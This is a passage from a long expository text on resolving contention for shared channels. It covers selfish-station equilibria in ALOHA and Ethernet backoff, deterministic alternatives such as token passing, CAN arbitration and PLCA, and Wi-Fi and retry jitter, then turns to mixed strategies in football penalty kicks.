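on average, and waiting is worth nothing. The two are equal when *p* = 1/(1 + *c*). If both stations send with this probability, neither can do better by changing, so this is the symmetric equilibrium. Each station's average payoff is zero, the same as if it never sent at all.

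An engineer who wanted the best common policy for such stations would maximise the payoff to each,

*p*(1 − *p*) − *cp*² = *p* − (1 + *c*)*p*².

The maximum is at *p* = 1/(2(1 + *c*)), exactly half the equilibrium probability, and is worth 1/(4(1 + *c*)) to each station.

| Cost of a collision | Equilibrium: sending probability | Equilibrium: payoff each | Best common policy: sending probability | Best common policy: payoff each |
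|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

When *c* is 1, a station that knows its partner is following the best common policy can raise its own payoff from 1/8 to 1/2 by sending in every slot. The partner's payoff falls to −1/4, because every frame it sends now collides. If both stations do this, they collide in every slot and get −1 each. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for NOMA-ALOHA* (2018) reports the same conflict in a radio network where each user has three choices in each slot. There, the common policy with the highest average payoff is not an equilibrium, and a user who departs from it slightly can gain at the other's expense.

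When collisions carry no penalty, a selfish station has no reason to hold back. *Stackelberg Contention Games in Multiuser Networks* (2008) proves that a set of policies is then an equilibrium if and only if at least one user always sends, so at most one user ever gets through. *Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks* (2010) adds that the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to send all the time, although *N* users who each sent with probability 1/*N* would all get through some of the time.

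The penalty for a collision, *c*, also determines how efficiently selfish stations use the channel. With *N* stations, sending and waiting are equally good for each one when the chance that all the others stay silent is *c*/(1 + *c*). For a hundred stations and *c* = 1, this gives about 0.7 attempts per slot, and 35 per cent of slots succeed, close to the maximum of 37 per cent. If *c* is only 0.01, the stations make about 4.6 attempts per slot and fewer than 5 per cent of slots succeed.

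The selfish game also has two asymmetric equilibria, in which one station always sends and the other always waits. *CSMA Local Area Networking under Dynamic Altruism* (2012) compares the game to chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Choosing an asymmetric equilibrium without agreement is risky. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in chicken, the players crash if each aims for the equilibrium it likes best.

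MacKenzie and Wicker, in *Stability of Multipacket Slotted Aloha with Selfish Users and Perfect Information*, study a longer version in which stations stay until they succeed and value early success more than late success. They consider only equilibria in which every station has the same policy, because the stations are indistinguishable. When such a policy mixes sending and waiting, the two must have equal value, so a selfish station gains nothing by randomising. Its probability of sending is the one that leaves the other stations indifferent. The equilibrium therefore shows which probabilities give no station a reason to change, but only weakly explains why any particular station would randomise.

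### Rules that selfish stations would keep

A selfish station can gain by breaking Ethernet's backoff rule. Suppose station A always waits zero slots after a collision, while station B follows the standard. If B draws zero, they collide again; otherwise, A goes first. As long as A has frames to send, B gets nothing through and discards a frame after every 16 attempts.

Selfish stations must also have reason to keep following a rule after bad luck. *Strategic Contention Resolution with Limited Feedback* (2016) counts a protocol as an equilibrium only if, after *any* history of attempts, no agent can expect to finish sooner by being the only one to depart from it. Rolling a die in the platonia dilemma fails this test because a player with a bad roll can expect to do better by ignoring it, which is why Hofstadter needed the button.

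Nadav, Amos Fiat and Yishay Mansour looked for rules that no station can gain by breaking. Each of *n* stations has one frame to send, hears everything on the channel and wants to finish as soon as possible, and sending carries no penalty. If the stations' probabilities depend only on the number of frames left, *k*, then in equilibrium each station sends with a probability of about 1/√*k*, up to a constant factor, instead of 1/*k*. A hundred stations then make roughly ten attempts per slot, and the expected delay grows exponentially with the square root of *n*.

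Deadlines change the incentives when *n* stations care only about getting through in time. If the number of slots available is above a threshold proportional to *n*, almost certainly all the stations succeed, but below another such threshold, none does. A plausible reason is that a station with little time left has nothing to lose by sending constantly. Nadav and colleagues used the threat of a deadline to build an equilibrium in which all *n* stations very probably finish within a small constant multiple of *n* slots. However, Christodoulou, Ligett and Pyrga point out in *Contention Resolution under Selfishness* that this protocol collapses completely if each transmission has a cost.

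Selfish stations can also avoid randomness if they have unique numbers. In *Adversarial Contention Resolution Games* (Chionas, Chlebus and colleagues, 2023), an adversary chooses which *k* of *n* numbered agents have a frame to send, and those agents are not told who the others are. In the paper's simplest protocol, agent 1 may send in slot 1, agent 2 in slot 2 and so on. If an agent collides in its own slot, another agent must have cheated, so it sends noise until slot *n* has passed. Agent 5 could finish early by sending in slot 2 if agent 2 has no frame, but if agent 2 does have one, agent 5 will not get through in any of the *n* slots.

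When two of *n* agents are sending, a better protocol takes only about log *n* slots. Each agent gets a different schedule and sends in exactly half the slots. Because the two schedules differ but have the same number of sending slots, each sender has a slot that the other leaves free, so both get through. Four slots are enough for six agents, and ten are enough for 252. Noise after an agent's last scheduled attempt again deters cheating.

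These protocols depend on an unusual assumption about rationality, which Chionas and colleagues make: an agent won't cheat if there is even one choice of senders for which cheating would make it worse off. For example, suppose agent 100 of 100 knows that one other agent has a frame. By sending in slot 1 instead of slot 100, it gains 99 slots unless the other sender is agent 1. If each of the others is equally likely to be the sender, the probability of that is only 1 in 99, so an agent that maximised its average result might well take the risk.

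Their analysis also shows that a protocol can be an equilibrium and still waste time. Any of their protocols for three or more senders would remain an equilibrium if it began with a thousand extra slots in which everyone sends. No message would get through in those slots, but nobody could gain by stopping alone, because at least two others would still collide.

### Why real stations comply

The designers of backoff protocols assumed from the start that users would cooperate. *Contention Resolution Against an Adversarial Scheduler* (2026) still describes sharing a channel as "a problem of cooperation", in which the players try to avoid both collisions and silence. According to Nadav, the designers' assumption was reasonable while networks were small and served a single organisation. MacKenzie and Wicker argue that it became unsafe as networks grew, because users can read open specifications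 and modify their own equipment to get better service.

Several things discourage cheating on an office Ethernet. The organisation that owns the cable usually owns the stations too, so its interests are close to those of the engineer who wrote the rule, and it gains nothing when one of its computers keeps another from sending. Network cards commonly carry out the backoff in a chip, which, much like Hofstadter's button, draws the number and acts on it without input from the user. IEEE's ruling also forbids manufacturers to sell stations that always retry at once, which would be the obvious way to cheat.

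A station also has little to gain by cheating. On the working network that Molle monitored, 94 per cent of one server's frames met no collision, so a dishonest backoff rule could have sped up only the other 6 per cent. A station that keeps its queue full has much more to gain, and if its neighbours belong to strangers, its owner loses nothing when they are delayed. The other stations can punish it, though, because it will still have frames to send when they retaliate. An agent with a single frame leaves as soon as it succeeds, and Chionas and colleagues note that the usual results about cooperation in repeated games don't apply to it.

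## Networks that replaced the random wait and networks that kept it

Random backoff can't guarantee that a frame will arrive by a particular time, or at all. This is acceptable for an office printer but not for a car's brakes. Engineers have several ways of sharing a channel without chance, but each requires information that random backoff doesn't need.

### Token passing

In token passing, a short message called the token travels round the stations in an agreed order. A station may send only while it holds the token, and it passes the token on after sending a frame, or at once if it has none to send. When each of *N* stations may send one frame per turn, none of them waits for more than *N* − 1 frames and *N* token transfers.

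IBM's Token Ring, Ethernet's main rival in the 1980s, worked this way. Each station must have a designated successor, and there must be exactly one token. If a station fails while holding the token, the others have to detect the failure and select one station to restart the network. Token Ring stations made the selection by comparing addresses.

Some networks use one machine to control the order in which the others send. In Ethernet POWERLINK, an industrial network that *Utilization of SDN Technology for Flexible EtherCAT Networks Applications* describes, a managing node signals each of the other nodes when to send. This makes delays easy to calculate, but the network depends on the managing node, which is why Metcalfe and Boggs had avoided a central controller.

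### Arbitration on the CAN bus

Most cars contain a Controller Area Network (CAN), which Bosch introduced in the 1980s. Every CAN frame begins with an identifier, and when several stations start at once, the one with the lowest identifier keeps sending. The network is wired so that if one station sends a 0 while another sends a 1, every station reads a 0. Each station checks the wire while it sends its identifier, and stops if it sends a 1 but reads a 0.

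Suppose A, B and C start together, with identifiers shortened to four bits.

| Bit | A (0101) | B (0110) | C (1001) | Heard by all | Drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | C |
| 2nd | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 3rd | 0 | 1 | – | 0 | B |
| 4th | 1 | – | – | 1 | – |

A sends the rest of its frame without interruption, and B and C try again when it has finished. Texas Instruments points out that contention on CAN therefore wastes no bandwidth. A frame's longest possible wait depends mainly on how much traffic has higher priority, so adding low-priority stations hardly affects an urgent frame. A low-priority frame, however, could wait for ever if more urgent ones filled the cable.

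No two stations may send the same identifier at once, because neither would drop out. A carmaker can ensure this because it designs the whole network. Every station must also hear the result of each bit before sending the next, so a bit has to last long enough for a signal to cross the cable and return. On a full-sized 10 Mb/s Ethernet that takes up to 45 microseconds, so comparing two 48-bit addresses this way would take about 2.2 milliseconds, nearly twice as long as sending the longest frame.

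### Tree splitting

Stations can also resolve a collision by dividing into groups that take turns. If a group contains one sender, its frame gets through. If it contains several, they collide and the group splits again. In older versions, each colliding station chooses its group at random. In *Priority-Based Network Access with Strict-Priority Scheduling in PLCA Multidrop Networks*, Elattar, Lou and Carle (2026) propose a version for cars and factories that splits the stations by station number.

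In one example, stations 1, 3 and 8 of a group of eight collide. Because three stations collided, the network divides the eight into three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, and 7 to 8. Stations 1 and 3 are both in the first group, so they collide again, and the network splits that group into 1 to 2 and 3 alone. Station 1 sends, then station 3. The second group stays silent, and then station 8 sends. Only short reservation signals collide, never frames, so the two collisions and the silence take 4.2 microseconds in all.

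Each split reduces a group to about half its size or less, so eight stations never need more than three levels of splitting. Random groups have no such limit, because two stations can keep choosing the same group. But splitting by number requires each station to have a unique number and to be able to tell silence, success and collision apart. The proposal also assumes that all stations know exactly how many have collided, which is hard to determine on a cable. A simpler rule that always splits a group in half would work without the count.

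### Switches

Most Ethernets avoid collisions by giving each station its own link to a switch, with separate paths for the two directions. A station can send at any time because no other station uses its path. Frames for the same destination still have to take turns, but they wait in a queue inside the switch. Because the switch holds every frame in that queue, it can easily send the urgent ones first.

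Switched Ethernet needs a port and a cable for every station. In a car, the wiring is the third heaviest and third most expensive component, according to Ciraolo's master's thesis, *Automotive Ethernet* (2024). This is a good reason to put several simple devices on one cable again, so the old problem of sharing a cable has returned in a new kind of Ethernet.

### Round robin on 10BASE-T1S

10BASE-T1S carries ten million bits a second over a single pair of wires. Up to eight stations can share the pair, according to IEEE (2023). They can use ordinary random backoff or take turns under a scheme called Physical Layer Collision Avoidance (PLCA).

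1. Station 0, the coordinator, sends a *beacon* lasting 2 microseconds, and every station sets a counter to zero.
2. The station whose number matches the counter may send. If it has a frame, it reserves the cable with a signal of 0.5 microseconds and then sends the frame.
3. When the frame ends, or after 3.2 microseconds of silence, every station adds one to its counter.
4. After the last station's turn, the coordinator sends another beacon.

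The turns are short when nobody uses them, which makes PLCA more efficient than a timetable with a fixed period for each station.

*PLCA Reconciliation Sublayer (RS)* (2021), a draft of the rules by the Ethernet standards group IEEE 802.3, lists what someone has to set up first. Every station needs a unique number, one must be station 0, all must use the same length of turn, and the coordinator must be set to allow the right number of turns.

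PLCA operates below the normal Ethernet procedure and leaves it unchanged. If a station tries to send during another's turn, PLCA reports a collision that never happened on the cable, and the station draws a random wait of zero slots or one. IEEE 802.3's *PLCA FAQ* explains that even the longer wait ends before the other station's frame does, so the station is always ready by its next turn, whichever wait it drew.

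### Eight stations, with and without chance

Suppose eight stations share a cable and all send frames of the maximum length, which take 1,214.4 microseconds. Under PLCA, the worst case for a station is to get a frame just after its turn and find that the other seven all have frames too. Elattar, Lou and Carle calculate its wait as one beacon, eight reservation signals and seven frames:

2 + 8 × 0.5 + 7 × 1,214.4 = 8,506.8 microseconds, or about 8.5 milliseconds.

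If all eight stations always have frames to send, every frame waits this long. If the other seven have nothing to send, a frame waits at most one beacon, seven silent turns and a reservation signal. This comes to 24.9 microseconds by the formula in *Orthogonal Code-Based Parallel Signaling for PLCA in Shared-Medium Ethernet* (Elattar, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026), and the average wait is about 14 microseconds.

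Under random backoff, a station doesn't wait if the cable is idle. If the cable is busy 5 per cent of the time, a new frame has a 95 per cent chance of going out at once. It is likely to collide only if it arrives while another station is sending and a third station also gets a new frame in that time, which happens to about one frame in 400. So on a quiet cable, random backoff usually gives a shorter wait than round robin.

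Under the idealised 1/*n* rule, each of the eight stations on a busy cable sends with probability 1/8 per slot. Each contest wastes about 1.5 slots, or 79 microseconds, and each station wins one contest in eight. A frame waits for seven others on average. The chance that at least *m* others go first is (7/8)ᵐ, which never reaches zero.

| Wait for the cable | Round robin | Random rule |
|---|---|---|
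| Idle cable, average | 14 µs | 0 |
| Idle cable, longest | 24.9 µs | 0 |
| All eight busy, average | 8.5 ms | 9.1 ms |
| All eight busy, exceeded by 1 frame in 100 | never above 8.5 ms | about 45 ms |
| All eight busy, exceeded by 1 frame in 1,000 | never above 8.5 ms | about 67 ms |

Round robin and random backoff have similar average waits on the busy cable because only one station can send at a time. If eight stations always have a frame ready, the average time a frame spends at the front of its station's queue is eight divided by the number of frames delivered per second, regardless of the order in which the stations send. Round robin mainly makes the waits more even, so nearly all its advantage is in shortening the longest ones. Under Ethernet's actual rule, the longest waits would be longer than under this idealised one because of the capture effect.

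A limit on the wait is useful only if it is short enough. Jochim and Kim (2025), in *A Call for Interest on 10BASE-T1S PLCA Latency Reduction Study*, report that PLCA is already in production cars, but they consider its delays too long for control loops, in which a computer reads a sensor and adjusts a brake. Control traffic in cars often needs access within about a millisecond. Jochim and Kim also calculate a maximum delay of 80.2 seconds for the most extreme case that the settings allow, with 255 stations each sending 256 frames per turn.

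### What the tests found

In *PLCA overview*, Beruto and Orzelli (2017) simulated six stations sending 60-byte packets under both schemes. Each station paused for a random time between packets, and a longer maximum pause meant a lighter load. The delays they report are in microseconds and include transmission time.

| Longest pause | Random, average | Random, longest | PLCA, average | PLCA, longest |
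|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 553 | 57,596 | 441 | 443 |
| 500 | 1,034 | 59,693 | 186 | 546 |
| 2,000 | 619 | 29,388 | 75 | 269 |
| 5,000 | 264 | 19,645 | 64 | 224 |

The top row fits the argument about averages. With no pauses, the average delay was only a quarter longer under random backoff than under PLCA, but the longest delay was 130 times as long.

The bottom row is harder to believe. At that load the cable should have been busy about 16 per cent of the time, yet one packet took nearly 20 milliseconds. A delay that long requires at least eight collisions of the same packet, which independent draws would almost never produce on a cable this lightly used. Perhaps the simulated stations' random numbers were correlated. Beruto and Orzelli worked for Canova Tech, the company proposing PLCA, which is a reason for some caution about their figures for the rival scheme.

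Figures from the supplier DigiKey look even worse for random backoff. Its *PLCA vs. CSMA/CD* (2023) gives average delays of 30 to 60 milliseconds for random backoff and 0.3 to 0.5 for PLCA, with eight stations and 64-byte payloads. If all eight stations always had a frame ready, an average delay of 30 milliseconds would mean the network carried only about 270 frames per second, or 2 per cent of the cable's capacity. The figure must include time spent in queues or measure something else.

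Ciraolo tested real hardware with three senders and found that delay was slightly lower under PLCA than under random backoff, and that the variation in delay was clearly lower, by about a millisecond. But Ciraolo measured delay as the gap between successive packets captured on the network. That gap depends mainly on how many packets get through, so the test gives little evidence of how long any packet waited.

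### Where PLCA still needs chance

A PLCA network falls back on random backoff when its coordinator fails. A station that stops receiving the coordinator's beacons counts up to turn 255, waits another 13 milliseconds and returns to the ordinary Ethernet procedure, according to Microchip's *Physical Layer Collision Avoidance (PLCA) Diagnostics*. The station goes back to taking turns when the beacons resume. OPEN Alliance's *OA 10BASE T1S Interoperability Test Suite v1.5* (2024), which carmakers and their suppliers use to check that devices work together, includes a test in which the whole network makes this change and then recovers.

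The stations also have to be numbered. A carmaker can do this at the factory, but if people add devices to a network later, the stations need to number themselves. With an extension called dynamic PLCA, a new station listens for a while to find which turns are unused, then takes the lowest one.

Identical stations that switch on together all detect the same signals and take the same turn. Baggett (2025), in *D-PLCA Follower Node ID Time Randomization*, simulated a coordinator and six such stations, which all had frames to send from the start. All six selected turn 1. After one got a frame through and claimed turn 1, the other five selected turn 2, and so on. There were 78 collisions, and the stations dropped 17 packets.

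To reduce collisions, Baggett proposed that each station wait a random number of cycles before choosing a turn. With a listening period of 128 cycles, the collisions fell from 78 to none, although the stations took 26 milliseconds to settle instead of 20. With 64 cycles, collisions fell from 77 to 6. According to Baggett's later proposal, *D-PLCA Node Count Increase*, by November 2025 new stations were to listen for 64 cycles plus a random delay of up to half that time. IEEE approved the standard that includes dynamic PLCA in February 2026, as IEEE 802.3 reported the following month.

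The stations must also agree on a coordinator. If two start sending beacons at the same moment, neither can hear the other, and they can lock up. A proposal to IEEE 802.3 (2025) would add a random amount to the time each station waits before trying to become coordinator.

An earlier proposal to IEEE 802.3 (2020) would have numbered stations in order of their hardware addresses, which requires no random choice. But the stations must first exchange addresses, and until they have numbers they can only do that by contending for the cable in the ordinary way, with random waits. Dynamic PLCA therefore uses chance mainly at the start, to give stations different numbers that they can keep using for as long as the network stays the same.

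### What each scheme has to know

| Scheme | What it needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Token passing | An agreed order and exactly one token | No token stops the network; two can cause collisions |
| CAN arbitration | Different identifiers, and bits that everyone hears in time | Senders with the same identifier damage each other's frames |
| Tree splitting by address | Unique addresses, and results that everyone hears | Two stations with one address can't be split |
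| PLCA | Unique numbers, one coordinator, equal turns | Stations collide or return to random backoff |
| Full-duplex switch | A separate link for every station | Stations on the same link have to compete for it |
| Random backoff | Independent draws, and news of one's own collisions | Stations with the same draws keep colliding |

Stations using random backoff need no new information when another station joins or leaves, so the method suits networks whose members nobody can list.

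### Wi-Fi

Nobody can assign numbers to all the stations sharing a Wi-Fi radio channel. Phones and laptops join and leave all the time, and a neighbouring network with a different owner may use the same channel. Some stations also can't hear each other, although they can all reach the access point that connects them to the internet.

A Wi-Fi station can't normally detect a collision while it sends, because its own signal drowns out any other. It therefore uses random waits to avoid collisions as well as to recover from them. If the channel is busy when the station has a frame to send, it draws a random number, usually from 0 to 15, and counts down in slots of 9 microseconds once the channel is free. If another station starts to send, the waiting station pauses its count and resumes it when the channel is free again. The receiver acknowledges each frame, and if no acknowledgement comes, the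 sender doubles the range it draws from, up to a maximum of 0 to 1,023.

The rule can also favour some traffic. Voice frames normally draw a number from only 0 to 3, so they tend to go first. But two voice frames have a 1 in 4 chance of drawing the same number, instead of 1 in 16.

Since Wi-Fi 6, an access point can schedule its own stations' transmissions, much like the managing node in POWERLINK. It still has to compete with neighbouring networks for the channel. It also can't schedule a station that hasn't reported having data to send, so Wi-Fi 6 sets aside some transmission periods that these stations choose among at random.

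### Retrying an overloaded server

Programs that use an online service face a similar problem when the service is overloaded. According to Goldberg and Lapinskas, they don't know how busy the server is or who else is trying to reach it, only whether their own requests succeed. Google Drive and Amazon's cloud service, AWS, both advise retrying with exponential backoff.

Clients that double their waits in step keep returning at the same time. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and turns away the rest. It fails briefly, and 1,000 clients lose their connection at the same moment. If they all wait one second before retrying and double the wait after each rejection, they return in bursts after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds, and so on. The server accepts 100 clients from each burst and then sits idle until the next. The tenth burst, which clears the last 100 clients, comes after 1,023 seconds,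 or about 17 minutes.

Engineers prevent this by adding *jitter*, a random variation in the wait. For example, each client can draw its first wait from between zero and one second, its second from between zero and two, and so on. Once these ranges are a few seconds long, the requests are spread out enough for the server to accept nearly all of them. Most of the 1,000 clients would get through in about 15 seconds and the rest within about half a minute.

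Unlike a shared cable, the server still gets some work done when all the clients arrive at once. Some requests would succeed even if every client waited the same time, so the waits need to differ only to make use of the time between bursts.

A server could assign the retry times itself, and web servers can already tell a client how long to wait. If the server gives every client the same time, they all come back at once. To spread them out, it has to track how many it has turned away and give them different times, which is extra work for a machine that is already overloaded. It also can't instruct clients whose requests never reach it.

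## A penalty taker and a goalkeeper

Two colliding stations would both gain if one could tell the other how long it will wait, but a footballer taking a penalty has to keep the choice of side secret, because a goalkeeper who knew it would dive that way. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, which is too short for the goalkeeper to see where it is going and get there, so goalkeepers have to pick a side at about the moment of the kick. The penalty is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, and choosing at random keeps the goalkeeper from knowing the side in advance.

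### The equilibrium of a penalty kick

Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, most of them in the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. Right-footed kickers tend to shoot to the goalkeeper's right and left-footed kickers to the goalkeeper's left. Palacios-Huerta calls this the kicker's natural side, and counts the few shots down the middle with it because professionals described the two as equally natural. The other side is the weak side. The kickers scored at these rates:

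| | Goalkeeper dives to weak side | Goalkeeper dives to natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to weak side** | 58.30% | 94.97% |
| **Kicker shoots to natural side** | 92.91% | 69.92% |

Suppose the kicker shoots to the weak side with probability *k*. The chance of a goal, in per cent, is then

- 58.30*k* + 92.91(1 − *k*) = 92.91 − 34.61*k* if the goalkeeper dives to the weak side, and
- 94.97*k* + 69.92(1 − *k*) = 69.92 + 25.05*k* if the goalkeeper dives to the natural side.

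A goalkeeper who knows *k* will dive to the side where a goal is less likely, so the kicker can count only on the smaller of the two numbers. As *k* rises, the first number falls and the second rises, so the smaller one is highest when they are equal. This happens at *k* = 22.99/59.66, or 38.5 per cent, where both numbers are 79.57.

The same reasoning applies to the goalkeeper. If the goalkeeper dives to the weak side with probability *g*, shots to the weak side succeed 94.97 − 36.67*g* per cent of the time and shots to the natural side succeed 69.92 + 22.99*g* per cent of the time. These rates are equal, again at 79.57 per cent, when *g* = 25.05/59.66, or 42.0 per cent. The kicker's and goalkeeper's probabilities therefore form an equilibrium.

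| | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker shoots to weak side | 38.54% | 39.98% |
| Goalkeeper dives to weak side | 41.99% | 42.31% |

The match is very close. A goalkeeper who knew that kickers chose the weak side 39.98 per cent of the time could exploit this by always diving there, but that would cut the scoring rate only to 79.07 per cent, or one goal fewer in 200 penalties.

### What the minimax theorem guarantees

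Without randomising, the best a kicker can do is guarantee a scoring rate of at least 69.92 per cent, by always shooting to the natural side. The best a goalkeeper can do is hold the rate to at most 92.91 per cent, by always diving to the weak side. Randomising with the right probabilities closes this gap, because the kicker can then guarantee at least 79.57 per cent and the goalkeeper can hold the rate to at most that.

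John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in every zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of options. If *S*(*k*, *g*) is the average score when the players use the randomised policies *k* and *g*, then

max*ₖ* min*g* *S*(*k*, *g*) = min*g* max*ₖ* *S*(*k*, *g*).

This is the *minimax theorem*. One player has a policy that averages at least this much against any opponent, and the opponent has a policy that concedes no more than this on average.

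The kicker has to choose the right odds, though. A kicker who tossed a fair coin could guarantee only 75.6 per cent, because a goalkeeper who knew this would always dive to the kicker's weaker side. That is still more than either fixed choice guarantees (58.30 and 69.92 per cent). The measure of value is therefore not convex, and the convexity argument fails because the goalkeeper's behaviour depends on the kicker's policy.

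### Whether real players randomise

In equilibrium, a kicker should score equally often on both sides, and each choice should be independent of earlier ones, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. Palacios-Huerta tested both predictions on the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each taken part in at least 30 penalties. At the usual 5 per cent level, about two of the 42 players should fail each test by chance alone. Three failed the first and two failed the second.

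The test of independence counts *runs*, which are unbroken series of choices of the same side. A goalkeeper who strictly alternated over 40 penalties would choose each side half the time but would have 40 runs, and kickers would soon notice the pattern. One goalkeeper in the sample chose each side 20 times and had 22 runs, compared with an average of 21 for independent choices. Alan Shearer, one of the two players who failed the test, had 21 runs in 31 penalties, compared with about 15 for independent choices.

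When people try to be random in experiments, their usual mistake is to switch too often. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players also did this when choosing where to serve, although a broader set of tennis data later showed no such habit. Footballers may have an advantage because they seldom take part in more than 15 to 20 penalties a season and could forget what they did last time. But Palacios-Huerta found that their choices were also independent of earlier ones in shoot-outs, where penalties follow one another quickly.

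The tests on single players are weak. One kicker scored 58 per cent of the time on one side and 85 per cent on the other, and still passed the test, because 40 penalties are too few to rule out luck. Combining the players gives a stronger test. If goalkeepers had chosen each side half the time, the combined test on kickers would have had a 70 per cent chance of detecting it.

Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose had published a similar study in 2002. Most of their players had taken part in five penalties or fewer, so they had to pool the data from different players, which can mislead. Suppose one kicker scores 90 per cent on both sides and usually shoots left, while another scores 70 per cent on both sides and usually shoots right. Each fits the theory, but in the pooled data shots to the left look better. Chiappori and colleagues therefore worked out which predictions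 should still hold when different players are pooled. Their data supported the basic ones, and so did Palacios-Huerta's.

Later results are mixed. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had professional players play an abstract version of the penalty game in a laboratory, and again they came very close to equilibrium. Sentana (2025), in *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, got results consistent with the theory from junior players who faced the same opponents repeatedly. But in another set of professional penalties, Sentana Lledo found that scoring rates were equal only when shots were classed simply as left or right. The rates differed when there were more target areas, which suggests that some kickers were not using their best shots often enough. Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, studied baseball and American football, where data are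 plentiful, and found that players departed from equilibrium. They note that many of the earlier studies with favourable results had small samples. Penalty takers seem to come close to the right odds, but the evidence doesn't justify concluding that professionals in general do.

### Why toss the coin?

Awkwardly, neither player has a reason to randomise in this equilibrium, just as in the one between selfish stations. If the goalkeeper dives to the weak side 42 per cent of the time, the kicker scores 79.57 per cent of the time on either side, so always shooting to the natural side would do as well as mixing. The goalkeeper is also indifferent between the two sides.

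Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that people often insist on a fair coin, although under standard decision theory any other coin would be just as good. Preferring a coin toss to a definite choice is also odd, because it means preferring to know less about one's own action.

One reply is that a random policy protects a player against a better predictor. Palacios-Huerta reports that professionals commonly keep written records of their opponents' penalties. A kicker who always chose his natural side would lose nothing at first, but once goalkeepers noticed, his scoring rate would fall from 79.6 to 69.9 per cent. Icard quotes Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who recommended mixed strategies in an early textbook because they do not "permit us to fall prey to our human frailty". Russell and Norvig make the same point in their remark about the pitfalls of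 predictability, but they add that randomising is usually not rational for an agent alone in its environment.

Protection is a good reason to randomise for a kicker with a long career, whose policy will become known. It seems weaker for someone who will take a single penalty against a stranger. But even that kicker may be unsure what the goalkeeper will do. Suppose the kicker knows only that the goalkeeper will dive to the weak side with a probability between 20 and 70 per cent, and judges each option by its worst expected result within that range. That result is 69.3 per cent for shooting to the weak side, 74.5 for the natural side and 79.6 for the equilibrium mixture, so by this standard the kicker should strictly prefer to randomise.

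Zollman finds a difficulty with this standard, using the example of a traveller choosing between two flights. If the kicker's coin lands on the natural side, the kicker is left with an option that rates 74.5. This is worse than the prospect before the toss, so the kicker would like to toss again, and the same would happen after the next toss. An agent who randomises for this reason has to be able to stick with the result.

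### Mixtures without coins

Another reply is that players need not randomise at all. Aumann, the economist who was sceptical of coin flips, took a player's mixed strategy to describe what the *other* players believe. On this reading, the kicker may have already decided where to shoot, and 38.5 per cent is the goalkeeper's estimate of the chance that the kicker chose the weak side. The equilibrium is then a pair of beliefs that neither player has reason to revise. This removes the puzzle, but the kicker still has no guidance on which side to choose.

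Game theorists sometimes also read the percentages as shares of a population, so that 38.5 per cent of kickers always shoot to the weak side. That reading doesn't fit the footballers, because all 22 kickers Palacios-Huerta tested used both sides, and none chose either side less than 19 per cent of the time.

In a 1973 reply, John Harsanyi explained how players could mix without tossing a coin or being indifferent. Each penalty is slightly different. Suppose that on a given day, a kicker's chance of scoring on the weak side is up to one percentage point better or worse than usual, with all values equally likely, and only the kicker knows by how much. Suppose the goalkeeper's chance of stopping a shot by diving to the weak side varies in the same way.

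In equilibrium, the kicker shoots to the weak side whenever shooting there is at least 0.23 points better than usual, and the goalkeeper dives there whenever diving there is at least 0.15 points better than usual. Each player therefore has a definite best choice on almost every occasion. But because neither can see the other's private difference, each knows only how often the other will choose the weak side, which is 38.3 per cent of the time for the kicker and 42.4 per cent for the goalkeeper. As the private differences shrink, these figures approach the original 38.5 and 42.0. Harsanyi proved that small private differences can reproduce random behaviour in this way in nearly all games, a result game theorists call *purification*.

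This balance holds only if goalkeepers dive to the weak side between 40.3 and 43.7 per cent of the time. Above that range, every kicker would prefer the natural side, however good the weak side felt that day. Below it, every kicker would prefer the weak side. Opponents must also be unable to detect the private differences. Palacios-Huerta found that the choices of eight of the 42 players were related to the opponent's choice on the same penalty, and wondered whether some players could read an opponent's face. But the test was so lenient that about eight players would be expected to show such a link by chance. Purification therefore still relies on something the opponent can't predict, but its source is the player's body and mood rather than a coin.

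### Kadane and Larkey's objection

In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey questioned whether players should aim for equilibrium. They argued that a Bayesian should treat an opponent like any other uncertain part of the world. The kicker should use everything they know about the goalkeeper to estimate the probability of each dive, then shoot to the side with the better chance of scoring. On this view, the kicker doesn't need to calculate an equilibrium, and playing one is a mistake unless the goalkeeper is playing it too.

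When a goalkeeper departs from equilibrium, a kicker can score more by always shooting to one side than by following the equilibrium policy. Against a goalkeeper who dives to each side half the time, a kicker who always shoots to the natural side scores 81.4 per cent. Against one who dives to the natural side 70 per cent of the time, always shooting to the weak side scores 84.0 per cent. The equilibrium policy scores 79.6 per cent against both, so it gains nothing from their mistakes. Icard describes an experiment by Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu in which people played for money against an opponent. Most produced fairly random sequences, but a few did as well or better with simple deterministic rules, apparently because they had noticed patterns in the opponent's play.

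Harsanyi replied in the same issue of the journal that players who know each other to be rational should derive their probabilities from that knowledge. This is of limited help because real opponents are not perfectly rational. A more practical difficulty is that the goalkeeper is also making estimates. In Icard's example, a kicker has gone right three times in a row. The goalkeeper expects right again, the kicker foresees this and considers left, the goalkeeper foresees that, and neither reaches a stable conclusion.

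A Bayesian kicker can still estimate the risk. Always shooting to the natural side gains 1.8 points against the goalkeeper who dives evenly, but loses 9.7 points if the goalkeeper has foreseen it, so it is worth trying only if the chance of being foreseen is below about 16 per cent. Kadane and Larkey are right that a kicker with good estimates should use them. The equilibrium policy is for a kicker who can't make a trustworthy estimate in the time available, or who suspects that the goalkeeper's estimates are better.

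### Forecasting against an adversary

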